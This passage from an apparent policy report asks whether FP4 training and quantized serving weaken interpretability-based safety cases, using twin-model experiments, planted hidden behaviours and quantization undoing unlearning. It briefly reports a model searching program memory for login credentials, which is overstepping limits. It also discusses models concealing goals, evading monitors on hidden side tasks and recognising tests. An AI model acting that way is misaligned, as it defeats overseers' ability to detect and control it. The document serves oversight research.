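The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Lu and Zhang's (2026) study of what models remember, *What the Loss Curve Misses*. They trained pairs of small transformers in BF16 and in simulated 4-bit formats, giving both models in a pair the same text in the same order. The text included biographies of invented people, each of whom appeared between 1 and 256 times. They then asked the models for details such as a person's employer and measured how many appearances a model needed to learn a fact.

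| NVFP4 compared with BF16 | Biographies only | Biographies mixed with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in loss | 0.5% | 2% |
| Appearances needed | 1.32 times as many | 1.52 times as many |
| Appearances needed, both models tested in BF16 | 1.26 times as many | 1.30 times as many |
| Appearances needed, at equal loss | 1.25 times as many | 1.22 times as many |

The third row matters most because testing in BF16 removes the rounding error from the finished model, so the remaining gap must come from what the models learned. This gap barely affects the loss, because common facts count far more toward it. In the biography-only text, half of all the facts the model read were about people who appeared 256 times.

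Much of the gap comes from noise in the gradients. When Lu and Zhang rounded only the backward pass, the loss hardly changed, but the model still needed more appearances per fact. Random noise of the same size, added to BF16 gradients, had the same effect. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. If r is the average squared error relative to the average squared gradient, noise makes that typical size grow by √(1 + r), so each appearance of a fact moves the weights less:

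appearances needed = √(1 + r) × appearances needed without noise

If the noise is as large as the gradient itself, r is 1 and the model needs 1.41 times as many appearances. Raising the learning rate didn't make up for this in the experiments, although in theory it should. The noise also pushes the weights in random directions, and a higher learning rate amplifies those pushes too. In a test with noise at twice the NVFP4 level, the random pushes accounted for about two thirds of the lasting harm.

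NVIDIA's remedies helped less with facts than with the loss. On the biography-only text, Lu and Zhang's version of the published recipe closed 60 percent of the loss gap but 42 percent of the gap in appearances. Most of the experiments used models with 40 million parameters, and a large model trained on trillions of tokens may behave differently.

This study undermines the argument that two models with nearly the same loss must be nearly the same inside. It also suggests looking for differences in rare features. A model that learns rare facts more slowly in FP4 may also form rare features later or more weakly, including some that matter for safety. But Lu and Zhang measured only recall, and a model could know fewer rare facts yet store the ones it knows in a form that is just as easy to interpret.

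### The twin experiment

A proper test would be to train two models with the same architecture, data, data order and starting weights, one in BF16 and one in FP4, and have researchers look for the same things in both. Companies already train such pairs. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* both compare the losses of BF16 and FP4 models, but not their features. NVIDIA also looked inside its two copies of Nemotron 3 Nano, but it counted zeros and examined channel sizes rather than features. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of SAEs or circuits for any of these pairs, so the quickest way to start would be to give interpretability researchers access to the checkpoints.

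The experiment needs several random seeds per format, not just one pair of models, because models can differ a lot by chance. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that training runs with different seeds developed markedly different internal maps early on and kept them. Using several seeds would show how much two BF16 models differ from each other. With five seeds per format, a standard statistical test would detect only differences between formats larger than about 1.5 times the typical spread between seeds.

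Training an SAE adds randomness of its own. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) trained an SAE twice on the same model with different seeds and sampled 300 features from the first. Only 23 percent had a counterpart in the second that was active on the same tokens and had the same effect on the model when removed. Even among pairs with a correlation above 0.9, only 59 percent had the same effect when removed. Twins need separate SAEs, unlike Duan's rounded models, so this randomness would affect a comparison between twins.

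Three measurements would cover most of what inspectability means in practice:

| Measurement | What to compare | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| SAE quality | Variance explained outside the dominant direction, and how often features have a counterpart with the same effect | Outliers can make an SAE look better than it is |
| Circuit size | The smallest circuit that performs a task with a set accuracy, averaged over many tasks | A model that is worse at the task may have a different circuit for that reason alone |
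| Planted behavior | How often, and how quickly, researchers find a hidden behavior that someone trained into both twins | The behavior may be weaker in one twin |

Searching for planted behaviors comes closest to what safety researchers need, but it takes the most work. If researchers found 80 percent of planted behaviors in BF16 models and 60 percent in FP4 models, the experiment would need about 80 separate searches per format to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Human teams could hardly do that many, so automated agents would have to do most of the searching. The searchers also shouldn't know which format a model was trained in.

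Computing power is not the obstacle. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 140 chip-hours at the BF16 speed NVIDIA measured on Llama 3 8B. Ten such models would take about 1,400 chip-hours, perhaps somewhat more because small models use chips less efficiently. Collecting activations for the SAEs also takes little computing power. In Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, one machine with eight chips recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, at 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, the 3 billion tokens used for its SAE took about 480 chip-hours.

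For common features, the difference between formats will probably be smaller than the difference between seeds, because the losses are close and the residual stream stays in 16 bits. The difference for rare features is much harder to predict, so the planted behaviors should range from appearing a handful of times in the training data to appearing thousands of times, as the biographies did in Lu and Zhang's study. Before the search begins, the experimenters should check that each behavior is equally strong in both twins. Otherwise, they would count a behavior that FP4 training failed to teach as one that researchers failed to find.

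## Does an inspection of one copy of a model hold for the copy that is deployed?

Findings about one copy of a model hold for another only if the two copies compute nearly the same thing. Copies with the same weights can still differ, because a server may round activations, store intermediate results in a low-precision format, or add numbers in a different order. Researchers can imitate most of this, but only if they know exactly how the developer serves the model.

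### Which copy do users meet?

A developer keeps master weights during training, then typically releases a BF16 checkpoint (a file with the finished weights) and one or more smaller versions for serving. Researchers usually inspect the BF16 version, but users are more likely to use a smaller one because it costs less to run. In NVIDIA's tests with AI agents, the NVFP4 version of Nemotron 3.5 Super produced text 2.43 times as fast as the BF16 version, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*.

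NVIDIA made the NVFP4 version of Nemotron 3 Super by rounding the post-trained model, which took less than two hours on eight chips. *Nemotron 3 Super* shows that this rounding differs from the rounding during pretraining, although both use NVFP4:

| Part of the model | Pretraining | NVFP4 release |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, first 85% of the network | NVFP4 | NVFP4 |
| Experts, final 15% | BF16 | NVFP4 |
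| Mamba projections, first 85% | NVFP4 or MXFP8 | FP8 or BF16 |
| Attention output projections | BF16 | FP8 or BF16 |
| Weights that share a scale | 16 × 16 | 16 |

The experts in the table are the ones the router chooses for each token. The released version keeps 99.8 percent of the BF16 version's accuracy on the median benchmark. But the last experts never ran in 4 bits during pretraining, so pretraining could not adapt them to that precision.

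For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA supplemented the rounding with quantization-aware distillation, which trains a quantized model to imitate the original's predictions. This training presumably changed the weights, so a researcher can't recreate the served version just by rounding the BF16 version.

The public files for gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 contain the 4-bit expert weights that the developers used in the last stage of training, so researchers don't have to guess how the developers rounded them.

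### How far apart are the copies?

Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, measured the difference between original and rounded models with the KL divergence:

KL = average of log(p_original(text) ÷ p_rounded(text))

The average is over texts that the original model generated, and p is the probability each model gives to a text. The KL divergence is also the average evidence one text provides about which copy wrote it. An auditor who has both copies can therefore estimate how many texts it takes to tell them apart. The table shows Lu and Ni's results for Mistral-7B, with only the weights rounded. The last column is calculated from these results and assumes that the server samples from the model's unaltered probabilities.

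| Weight format | KL per 256-token text | Texts needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers | 0.127 | 36 |
| FP8 | 0.473 | 10 |
| 4-bit integers | 12.1 | 1 |

A single short answer would usually be enough to identify the 4-bit copy, but that doesn't mean the copy is much worse. It scored 73.2 percent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 74.8 percent for the model in BF16.

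The number of bits doesn't reliably predict how much a rounded copy of a model differs from the original. Rounding Qwen3-8B to 4-bit integers gave a KL divergence of 29.7, while the same rounding gave 193 for Qwen3-32B. Nearly all of the difference came from one matrix in Qwen3-32B's last layer. Rounding that matrix alone gave 196, while rounding all the others gave 27. Lu and Ni found nothing unusual in the matrix's weights and detected the problem only when they combined its rounding errors with its gradients.

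### Expanding 4-bit weights loses nothing

An inspector who has the 4-bit file can convert it to BF16 without further rounding. Suppose an MXFP4 weight is stored as 3 with a scale of 2⁻⁷. Its value is 3 ÷ 128, or 1.5 × 2⁻⁶, which BF16 can represent exactly. This works for every FP4 value, except at extreme scales that real weights don't need, because BF16 has more mantissa bits and a power-of-two scale changes only the exponent.

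In NVFP4, an FP4 value has at most two significant binary digits and its E4M3 scale has at most four, so their product has at most six, which fits within BF16's eight. The 32-bit scale for the whole table may not fit, but software can apply it separately after the multiplication.

The original model's weights can't be recovered from the 4-bit file. At a scale of 1, for example, FP4 rounds weights of 0.8 and 1.2 both to 1.

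Expanded weights take up much more memory. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* lists the larger model at 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. In BF16, its 116.8 billion parameters would take about 218 gibibytes and need at least three such chips. A tool could avoid this by expanding one layer at a time and discarding each expanded layer after use.

### What the weight file leaves out

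Inspectors also have to reproduce the rounding of activations, which the weight file may not specify. The NVFP4 version of Nemotron 3 Super rounds the inputs of its experts to NVFP4, with scales that the software computes from each input at run time. When NVIDIA measured the speed of gpt-oss-120b, it combined the MXFP4 weights with MXFP8 activations and stored attention keys and values in FP8. Another host could serve the same file with BF16 activations. Even NVIDIA's BF16 baseline for Nemotron 3 Super stores keys and values in FP8.

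A researcher can imitate activation rounding by rounding the input to each matrix multiplication and converting it back to BF16 before multiplying. This is simple if the developer has published the format, the block size and the rule for setting the scales.

Settings outside the weights can change a model's behavior without affecting its accuracy. In Nemotron 3 Super, each Mamba layer stores its summary of the earlier text in a cache. NVIDIA switched this cache from FP32 to FP16 in an early version of the model and left everything else in its usual format. Accuracy on the programming test LiveCodeBench hardly changed, from 72.9 to 73.2 percent, but the model's answers became 37 percent longer. On another programming test, its answers grew by only 2 percent.

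The answers probably became longer because rounding errors accumulated in the cache. If the cache keeps a share A of its old content at each step, and rounding adds an error e, the total error after t steps is

total error = e_t + A e_(t−1) + A² e_(t−2) + …

With A = 0.99, equal errors with the same sign add up to 100 times a single error. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 7 times a single error. Rounding to the nearest value tends to produce errors that repeat, so NVIDIA switched to stochastic rounding, which brought the answers back to their normal length.

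Anthropic had a more serious problem with its Claude models in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults. One, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, was a bug in the compiler, the software that translates a model's code into instructions for Google's TPU chips. *Anthropic full postmortem* (Kellogg, 2025) explains that the system computed the scores for possible next tokens in BF16 but combined them in FP32. This mismatch exposed a bug in the step that picks the highest-scoring tokens.

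Inspecting Claude's activations would not have revealed this fault, because it occurred after the model had computed its scores. Anthropic's own tests did not detect the degradation either. The company explains, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chips, so the same model could work properly on one and badly on another.

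Even BF16 can be too coarse for some calculations. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the loss of Pythia-70M, the small model in Duan's rounding tests, rose from 4.55 in FP32 to 6.68 in BF16. Storing the weights in BF16 but calculating in FP32 gave 4.56, so the BF16 arithmetic caused nearly all of the increase. The model's token scores are typically around 1,061, where neighboring BF16 numbers are 8 apart, but the top two scores typically differ by only 0.73. The paper therefore uses FP32 for Pythia-70M.

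### What else do the tools need?

Many interpretability tools use gradients to estimate how much a feature contributes to an answer. In a model with rounding steps, these tools need the same straight-through estimator that low-precision training uses. Without it, they would estimate that features before a rounding step contribute nothing.

The estimator can be wrong for small values because it treats changes to an activation as if the next layer received them unrounded. In an NVFP4 block with an outlier of 60, raising an activation from 0.2 to 1 has no effect, because both values round to 0. Raising it from 2.4 to 2.6 changes the rounded value from 0 to 5. Researchers should therefore confirm important results by changing the feature and running the model with rounding switched on.

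The gradients also need enough precision. Lu and Ni used squared gradients to predict how much damage rounding would do to Qwen3-8B. When they calculated the gradients in BF16, three or four texts in one set of 512 made the prediction about four times too high. For one of them, the BF16 result was more than 1,200 times the FP32 result. Running the gradient calculation for the lower half of the network in FP32 removed most of the error. Averaging gradients over many texts to identify important features could go wrong in the same way.

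Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because a tiny change in a score can send a token to a different expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, FP32 and BF16 copies disagreed on 12 percent of routing decisions. A researcher who traces a circuit in one copy may therefore be looking at experts that the other copy didn't use. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* describes a solution that engineers already use in reinforcement learning, in which software records the experts the serving system chose and makes the training system use the same ones. An inspection tool could do this too if the server keeps the records.

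Some activations are hard to access. Chips run a model as a series of small programs called kernels, and engineers fuse several operations into one kernel to avoid slow reads and writes to main memory. One kernel for DeepSeek-V4 runs a whole expert layer, including both matrix multiplications and the nonlinear function between them. The layer's input and output still reach main memory, so an SAE trained on the residual stream isn't affected. But a researcher who wants the activations inside an expert has to modify the kernel or replace it with slower code.

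Modifying a kernel to inspect it can change the numbers it computes. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Google's TPUs. A program was meant to round numbers to 16 bits and subtract the results from the originals to find the rounding errors. The compiler skipped the rounding inside a fused kernel, so every error came out as 0. When engineers split the kernel to look inside, the numbers passed through 16-bit memory and were rounded. Google's engineers now pause the chip and read the values without changing the kernel, but outside researchers rarely have this access.

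### Why do the same weights give different results?

The result of floating-point addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258. Kernels usually add in FP32, where the errors are much smaller, but the order still affects the result.

A server's workload can change this order. The AI company Thinking Machines, which Willison quotes, found that outputs vary mainly because the number of requests a server processes together keeps changing. Lu and Ni found that this number had almost no effect when the software kept using the same kernels. Both findings can be true if a changing workload affects outputs mostly by making the software choose a different kernel or split up a sum differently.

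Running Qwen3-8B with different kernels produced a KL divergence of about 0.2 per 768-token text between the outputs. Per token, rounding Mistral-7B's weights to 8-bit integers had an effect only about twice as large as the change of kernel, while rounding them to 4-bit integers had an effect well over a hundred times as large. An auditor who compares outputs could therefore mistake a different kernel for 8-bit weights, but would be unlikely to mistake it for 4-bit weights.

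A finer format reduces this noise. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) compared the probabilities that training and serving software computed from the same weights. The mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16, and in BF16 it grew as answers got longer.

DeepSeek-V4 avoids the problem by adding numbers in a fixed order. Its kernels are batch-invariant: a token's result is identical to the last bit whichever other requests the chip processes at the same time. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek also designed the kernels to give matching results in pretraining, post-training and serving.

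This would let an auditor with the same weights, software and type of chip run a recorded conversation by itself and obtain exactly the activations that occurred on a busy server. The auditor could also modify a kernel to record more activations and check whether the final scores still match bit for bit. If they do, the modification almost certainly didn't disturb the calculation.

However, an exact match shows only that two systems agree on the tested conversations, and a server could still handle others differently. Companies that host DeepSeek-V4 with their own software may also get results that don't match bit for bit.

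Reproducibility can also slow a server down. Lu and Ni found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a serving program, ran at 55 percent of normal speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of about 34 percent for SGLang, another serving program. DeepSeek says its own kernels add minimal overhead. Even a large slowdown would be acceptable for an audit, but the auditor can reproduce users' conversations exactly only if the public server also uses batch-invariant kernels.

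### Can rounding undo a safety fix?

Rounding a model's weights can bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove. Unlearning methods train a model to forget specific material, such as private data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested several that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the targeted knowledge in full precision, but 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits.

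This happens because these methods change the weights very little. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that a weight often rounds to the same value before and after unlearning if the change is small compared with the rounding step. If weights are spread evenly between thresholds, then

chance that the rounded weight changes = size of change ÷ rounding step

A change of 2 percent of a step would leave 98 percent of the rounded weights exactly as they were before unlearning.

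Newer unlearning methods let less of the removed knowledge return after rounding. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of knowledge after rounding to 8 or 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results at 4 bits. A score for remaining knowledge rose from 19.4 to 28.8 on news articles but fell from 30.9 to 25.5 on books.

The same reasoning applies to any fix that changes the weights only slightly, although these studies tested only unlearning. A developer could confirm that a fix works in the BF16 copy and then lose part of it in the 4-bit copy. DeepSeek's method is safer in this respect because the later stages of training already use the rounded expert weights, so the developer could notice during training if rounding removed a fix.

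### Cheaper arithmetic for the inspectors

Inspectors can use low-precision formats to train their own tools. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, from Goodfire, describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B with eleven combinations of number formats. Both language models ran in BF16, so the experiment tested only the precision of the SAEs.

Using short formats for the weights and matrix multiplications did almost no harm, but using them for the optimizer's running averages caused problems. The table shows how well SAEs with 32,768 features reconstructed Gemma's activations at the start of a text, where they are about 14 times as large as usual. The SAEs were not trained on such tokens.

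| Optimizer's averages | Weights | Error compared with full precision |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | 0.99 times |
| BF16 | BF16 | 1.22 times |
| 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | BF16 | 2.1 times |
| 8-bit integers | BF16 | 23 times |
| FP8 | BF16 | 66 times |

A standard benchmark with 113 classification tasks did not detect the damage from 8-bit averages, because the damage affects tokens with very large activations, which are rare. Researchers who use low-precision SAEs for safety work should therefore also test them on unusual inputs.

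Low precision can also distort a comparison between models. In one SAE design, which learns a threshold for each feature, full precision led to about 17 active features per token, while 8-bit averages led to about 70. Two teams using different precisions could mistake such a gap for a difference between the models they study. Keeping the averages for the thresholds in full precision largely removed the gap.

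The savings made it possible to train an SAE with 1,048,576 features on a single H100 chip. An SAE of this size for Gemma has about 4.8 billion weights, more than Gemma itself, and doesn't fit on the chip in full precision. Half of the gain came from recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which alone allowed 524,288 features in full precision. The shorter formats doubled that number.

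The million-feature run lasted only 200 steps, and chanind-goodfire measured quality only up to 524,288 features. The run used 8-bit averages, but BF16 averages needed 54 of the chip's 79 gibibytes at the same size, so researchers could probably train an SAE this large without the riskier 8-bit setting. These savings reduce the resources an inspection needs whether the model under study was trained in BF16 or FP4, but they don't remove any extra work that FP4 might cause.

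## Should safety cases based on interpretability limit training formats?

The evidence doesn't yet justify a ban on low-precision training formats. Interpretability supports only a small part of today's arguments that AI models are safe, and nobody has shown that low precision makes it less reliable. But developers should now tell independent evaluators which formats they use and inspect the version of a model that users get, which would burden them far less than a ban.

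### A safety case in six claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a developer wants to release a coding agent and has to show that it won't secretly sabotage its users' software. An argument based on SAE features could run as follows:

| Claim | How low precision could undermine it |
|---|---|
| 1. The SAE captures most of what the agent's activations represent. | Outliers can make a poor SAE look accurate. |
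| 2. One of its features is active when the agent conceals something. | The feature may be visible in the residual stream but round to 0 before the next layer uses it. |
| 3. If the agent had a habit of concealment, the researchers would probably have found it. | FP4 training may leave rare features weaker, so the researchers could miss more. |
| 4. They found no concealment in a wide range of realistic tasks. | No extra problem, as long as they test the deployed copy. |
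| 5. The deployed copy computes nearly the same thing as the inspected one. | Rounding the weights, activations or stored keys and values can change the computation. |
| 6. Monitoring would catch most of what the researchers missed. | An alarm set on BF16 activations may go off too rarely or too often on a rounded copy. |

If all six hold, the developer concludes that the deployed agent is safe enough.

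Developers can fix most of these weak points without changing how they train models. For example, they can apply the next layer's rounding to the activations they record, and they can set the alarm on the deployed copy.

Claim 3, that the researchers would have found a habit of concealment if the model had one, is harder to defend. It depends on a detection rate. Researchers can only estimate that rate by planting bad behaviors in models and counting how many an inspection finds. A rate measured on BF16 models may not apply to a model trained in FP4.

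Even without a change of format, these rates are very imprecise. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which an automated audit caught 7 of 10 odd behaviors that researchers had given to versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5. That result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The audit also tested the models' behavior rather than their features. In another exercise, human investigators traced the cause of problem behavior in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to be subtly misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developers didn't want. That was the only major exercise in which Anthropic tried hard to hide the flaw. Nobody could detect a moderate effect of number format with so few trials.

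### How much weight does interpretability carry now?

Anthropic's February report is one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and rates the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic bases this on four claims:

- Earlier models and the training process gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
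- Tests found no such goals.
- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the tests.
- It was too weak at hidden reasoning and at long, complex plans to do great harm unnoticed.

Interpretability mainly supports the claim that the model couldn't have hidden its goals. Anthropic says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to settle this from those states alone. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks looking for problems in Opus 4.6. Anthropic thinks this would probably have revealed a misaligned goal that was active in many situations, but probably not one that was active only in situations the researchers didn't study.

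Anthropic also uses interpretability to make its other tests more trustworthy. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so Anthropic suppressed features that could lead Opus 4.6 to treat a situation as a test. It did this with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to or subtract from activations, and ran most of its important tests with and without this steering. If a number format made such features harder to find, the behavioral tests would lose some of their value too.

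Much of the other evidence doesn't require reading activations. When researchers replaced Opus 4.6's written reasoning with a paraphrase, the model solved math problems just as well, so it probably wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. When they told the model to carry out a hidden side task while a monitor read its reasoning, the model succeeded only 18 percent of the time.

Interpretability has since become more useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that puts activations into words. It uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One describes a vector from the residual stream, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The method revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 internally represented a situation as a test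 but didn't mention this in its text. In an automated benchmark, AI agents with this tool were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

The method reads the residual stream, which known low-precision recipes keep in 16 bits or more, so it should still work on models trained in FP4. We don't know whether its descriptions would be as good for an FP4 model.

Researchers also used interpretability to study incidents involving Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card (the safety and capability document released with it), describes how the model searched the memory of running programs for login credentials. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes. This is useful evidence about known incidents, but finding a problem that nobody suspects is harder.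 Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model also covers experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and tests of abilities such as keeping secrets.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. None of the eight is about features or circuits, although interpretability can help assess a model's goals. Nobody can yet fully measure misalignment as the company defines it. The definition, quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, refers to a hypothetical judge who fully understands the model, perhaps through "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

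METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR didn't repeat the company's measurements.

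OpenAI gives interpretability a less visible role. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) presents three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. Auditors can use interpretability, but OpenAI doesn't list it as a separate approach.

### How much would a less reliable inspection matter?

The harm from a less reliable inspection depends on how reliable it was before. Let p be the probability, before the inspection, that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and d the probability that the inspection would find such a goal. If the inspection finds nothing, and we ignore false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

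remaining probability = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

The table assumes that p is 5 percent and that changing the format lowers the detection rate by a quarter. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Kind of goal | Detection rate before → after | Remaining probability before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Active in many situations | 80% → 60% | 1.0% → 2.1% |
| Active only in rare situations | 20% → 15% | 4.0% → 4.3% |

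The remaining probability doubles for a goal that is active in many situations but hardly changes for a rarely active one, because the inspection would probably have missed that goal anyway.

Low precision is more likely to affect inspections for goals that appear only in rare situations. A goal that influences behavior in many situations should depend on features that are often active during training, and a model should learn those well in any workable format. A goal that appears only in rare situations may depend on rare features. FP4 models might learn these more slowly, just as they learned rare facts more slowly in Lu and Zhang's study. If so, FP4 would mostly weaken inspections that already provide little evidence.

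Other safeguards reduce the effect further if they are independent. If a behavioral audit also caught 70 percent of the goals active in many situations, the remaining probability would rise from about 0.3 to 0.6 percent. However, behavioral and interpretability evidence aren't fully independent, since Anthropic's behavioral tests use steering vectors.

This argument applies to today's tools. If researchers learned to find 80 percent of rare goals in BF16 models, a format that made those goals harder to find would become a much more serious problem.

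### Amodei and Nanda disagree about how reliable interpretability can become

As models become more capable, developers will no longer be able to argue that their models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, so safety cases will need better evidence about models' goals. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability can provide this evidence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case for interpretability in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Developers discover jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safety training, only by trying them. If researchers could look inside a model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge it has. Opacity also keeps AI out of uses where a few mistakes could do great harm, because developers can't fully limit a model's behavior. He set Anthropic the goal of using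 interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he added that understanding a model's internals might let researchers predict what it would do in situations they can't test.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he writes that he doesn't expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking whether a superintelligent system is safe, through interpretability or any other method. One reason is that researchers can find evidence of deception but can hardly prove that there is none. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90 percent of a model or 99.99 percent. He still thinks the field deserves investment, and he proposes combining interpretability with methods such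 as honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into revealing its intentions.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" because these simple classifiers work. He also said, in a passage reposted on the forum Tildes, that he no longer expected interpretability or anything else to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. By December 2025, his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by experiment. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

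The disagreement matters for number formats because rounding is least likely to damage strong features. Probes and steering vectors need a few directions that are strong enough to find. Amodei's goal of detecting most problems requires much wider coverage, including features that are weak or rarely active. A developer that expects to rely on near-complete inspection therefore has more reason to be cautious about FP4 than one that mainly uses probes.

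### Has anyone restricted formats to protect oversight?

As of early December 2026, no developer, government or standards body appears to have published a framework that restricts training formats to keep models interpretable. There are two partial precedents, one for considering oversight when designing a model and one for writing the number of bits into a rule.

The first is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a monitor can check those steps for signs of bad intentions. The paper warned that developers could lose this advantage, for example by adopting designs that reason in activations instead of text. It didn't call for a ban on any design, but recommended that developers measure how easy their models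 are to monitor, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train models and which ones to deploy.

Developers could treat number formats the same way, but they would first need an agreed measure of inspectability. They can test a text monitor fairly directly by checking how often it catches misbehavior. For a comparable test of interpretability tools, they would need to plant behaviors in models trained in different formats.

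Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 can't use information in long step-by-step reasoning unless the information appears legibly in its text. That argument would fail immediately for a model that reasoned without text. FP4 training poses a smaller and less certain risk to safety cases because it leaves the text and the residual stream readable.

US export controls show how a rule can take the number of bits into account. The version that the Commerce Department issued in October 2023 rates a chip by its total processing performance:

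performance = trillion operations per second × bit length

A chip gets a rating of 4,800, one of the rule's main thresholds, if it performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,200 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The rule uses a chip's highest rating. On NVIDIA's GB200, FP4 is four times as fast as BF16 and uses a quarter of the bits, so both formats give the same rating. On the GB300, FP4 is six times as fast as BF16, so it gives a rating 1.5 times as high.

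This is a precedent for the wording of a rule, not its purpose. The bit length serves only to compare chips' speeds, and the rule doesn't require any particular format. Laws about AI models are even less specific about formats. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk. Both thresholds count an FP4 operation the same as a BF16 operation.

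The export rule defines bit length by the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A ban on training below 8 bits that used this definition would allow weights with FP4 rounding errors, such as those in DeepSeek-V4's experts, which are rounded to FP4 but multiplied in FP8 during training. A rule meant to protect interpretability would have to cover the coarsest rounding that weights and activations go through, whatever format the chip uses to multiply them. It might have to cover gradients too, since Lu and Zhang traced much of the slower learning of rare facts to gradient noise.

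### Five policies compared

The costs in the table are rough, and the figure for the ban assumes a run of 10²⁶ operations on current chips.

| Policy | Added cost | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | Nothing | Developers can change formats without any check |
| Disclosure of formats | A few pages of documentation | Evaluators' ability to reproduce the model's arithmetic | Whether the format does any harm |
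| Inspection of the deployed copy | Some engineering work and slower software during audits | The link between the inspected model and the one people use | Whether training in few bits hid or weakened features |
| Fresh audit after every format change | Little for a new model, up to several person-weeks for a converted one | Findings about particular features | Whether the audit misses more than it used to |
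| Ban on training below 8 bits until twin-model evidence exists | About 6 percent more chip time | Against unknown effects of FP4 training | Rounding after training |

If developers cite interpretability as evidence that a model is safe, someone should check that the evidence applies to the model in use. Having no rule would be reasonable if developers used interpretability only for research.

Disclosing number formats is the easiest first step, and the other policies depend on it. A useful record would list the format of each type of layer in the forward and backward passes, any rounding added late in training, and the formats used for serving. Outsiders can't work this out from the published weights alone, since a developer can release a model trained in NVFP4 as a BF16 file, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3 Super.

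Developers may not want to publish these details, and few do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes training information as commercially sensitive but says the company will give outside evaluators deep access to what it can't make public. A METR team has started to get access similar to an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues didn't have that access for their review, but later teams could look up the formats in the training code. The public would then need only the evaluators' conclusion about whether the inspection covered the right model.

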